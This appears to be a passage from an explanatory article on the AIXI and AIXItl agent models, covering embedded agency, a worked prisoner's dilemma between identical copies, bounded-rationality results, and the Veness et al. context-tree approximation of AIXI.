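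An environment program can still imitate the consequences of damage to the agent's computer, for example by giving zero reward after the computer overheats, whatever the agent does from then on. If such environments have enough weight, the agent has a reason to keep the computer cool. Learning this in time is difficult, because the first accident may permanently disable the agent.

Hutter seems less worried. A comment on a LessWrong post, *The problem with AIXI*, summarises a conversation in which he suggested that an agent would form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, for example by seeing its hand write and then reading the text. By this account, the model would cover the agent's hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. Such a model would help to protect the robot's arm, but the objection concerns the part that the model might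 omit.

In one case from the discussion under *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, another player, Omega, wants a certain register in the agent's memory to be empty. A suitable agent could copy the contents to a hard drive and restore them later. AIXItl's nine steps include no operation for moving its own programs, so it could do this only if its designer had connected one of its actions to its memory. A rival built for this game would win easily, though partly because its designer knew about the register. The participant who raises these concerns concludes only that "AGI is not reduced to building better and better approximations of AIXI", which contradicts Hutter's reduction but is consistent with his theorem.

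### Playing against a copy

A game between two identical agents shows more precisely what the theorem leaves out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two identical computers running AIXItl with the same percepts always make the same move. A program that always cooperates would therefore earn 3 per round against its own copy.

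AIXItl may earn less, but this would not contradict the theorem. The theorem compares policy programs after the same history, with the same environments in ξ. In this game, replacing the agent also replaces its opponent, so the two programs face different environments.

Suppose the policy programs have found three equally weighted environment programs: one in which the opponent always cooperates, one in which it always defects, and one in which it makes the same move as the agent. If the agent looks only one round ahead, cooperating is worth 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, in units of the common weight. Both copies of the agent therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

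In the second round, only the last two environment programs remain. Cooperating is now worth 0 + 3 = 3 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2, so both copies cooperate. The result rules out the opponent that always defects, and the copies cooperate from then on.

In repeated play, the agent can learn that its opponent matches its moves, much as it learns which lever gives a reward, without knowing that the opponent is a copy. In a single round, it has no history to learn from, and AIXItl's design gives it no way to infer its opponent's program from its own. Other weights could make it cooperate at once or defect for longer.

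Game theorists have found that limits on the players can change the outcome of a game. Russell and Subramanian report that defection is the only equilibrium for unbounded players in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, but that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton with fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds. AIXItl has resource limits too, but they apply to its policy programs, and a policy program's claim does not account for the possibility that the opponent may be running the same vote.

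Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define intelligence without separating the agent from its environment. In their measure, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and space. They combine Russell's bounded optimality with Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, both of which assume an external world. Their framework covers an overheating computer, because a change to the agent's memory is an ordinary event in the environment. But it does not provide a method for finding a good embedded agent.

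### A useful example, and a design left aside

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, use AIXItl as an example of a goal-directed agent with a short, explicit program. One commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme in alignment theory, worries that a proposed measure of how agentic a program is would give some very agentic programs a low score, because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. The commenter suggests AIXItl as a possible case. Nobody could run AIXItl, but this doesn't affect the argument, which depends on the length of the program and not on its running time.

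In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a working approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. It replaces ξ with a mixture of much simpler models, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits, and it plans by sampling possible futures. It doesn't use AIXItl's proof search, claimed values or vote among policy programs.

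The models are context trees, each of which specifies how many recent bits matter in each situation. There are about $2\times10^{45}$ trees of depth at most eight, but they share most of their parts. A method called context tree weighting can therefore update the whole mixture after each new bit by changing only nine nodes. AIXItl has no comparable way to exploit similarities between its policy programs.

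This agent uses a restricted class of environment models and searches through possible futures, so it is closer to the bounded mixture that Hutter dropped in 2000 than to AIXItl. It is feasible because it is less general. For example, a tree of depth eight cannot represent a pattern that depends on anything more than eight bits back.
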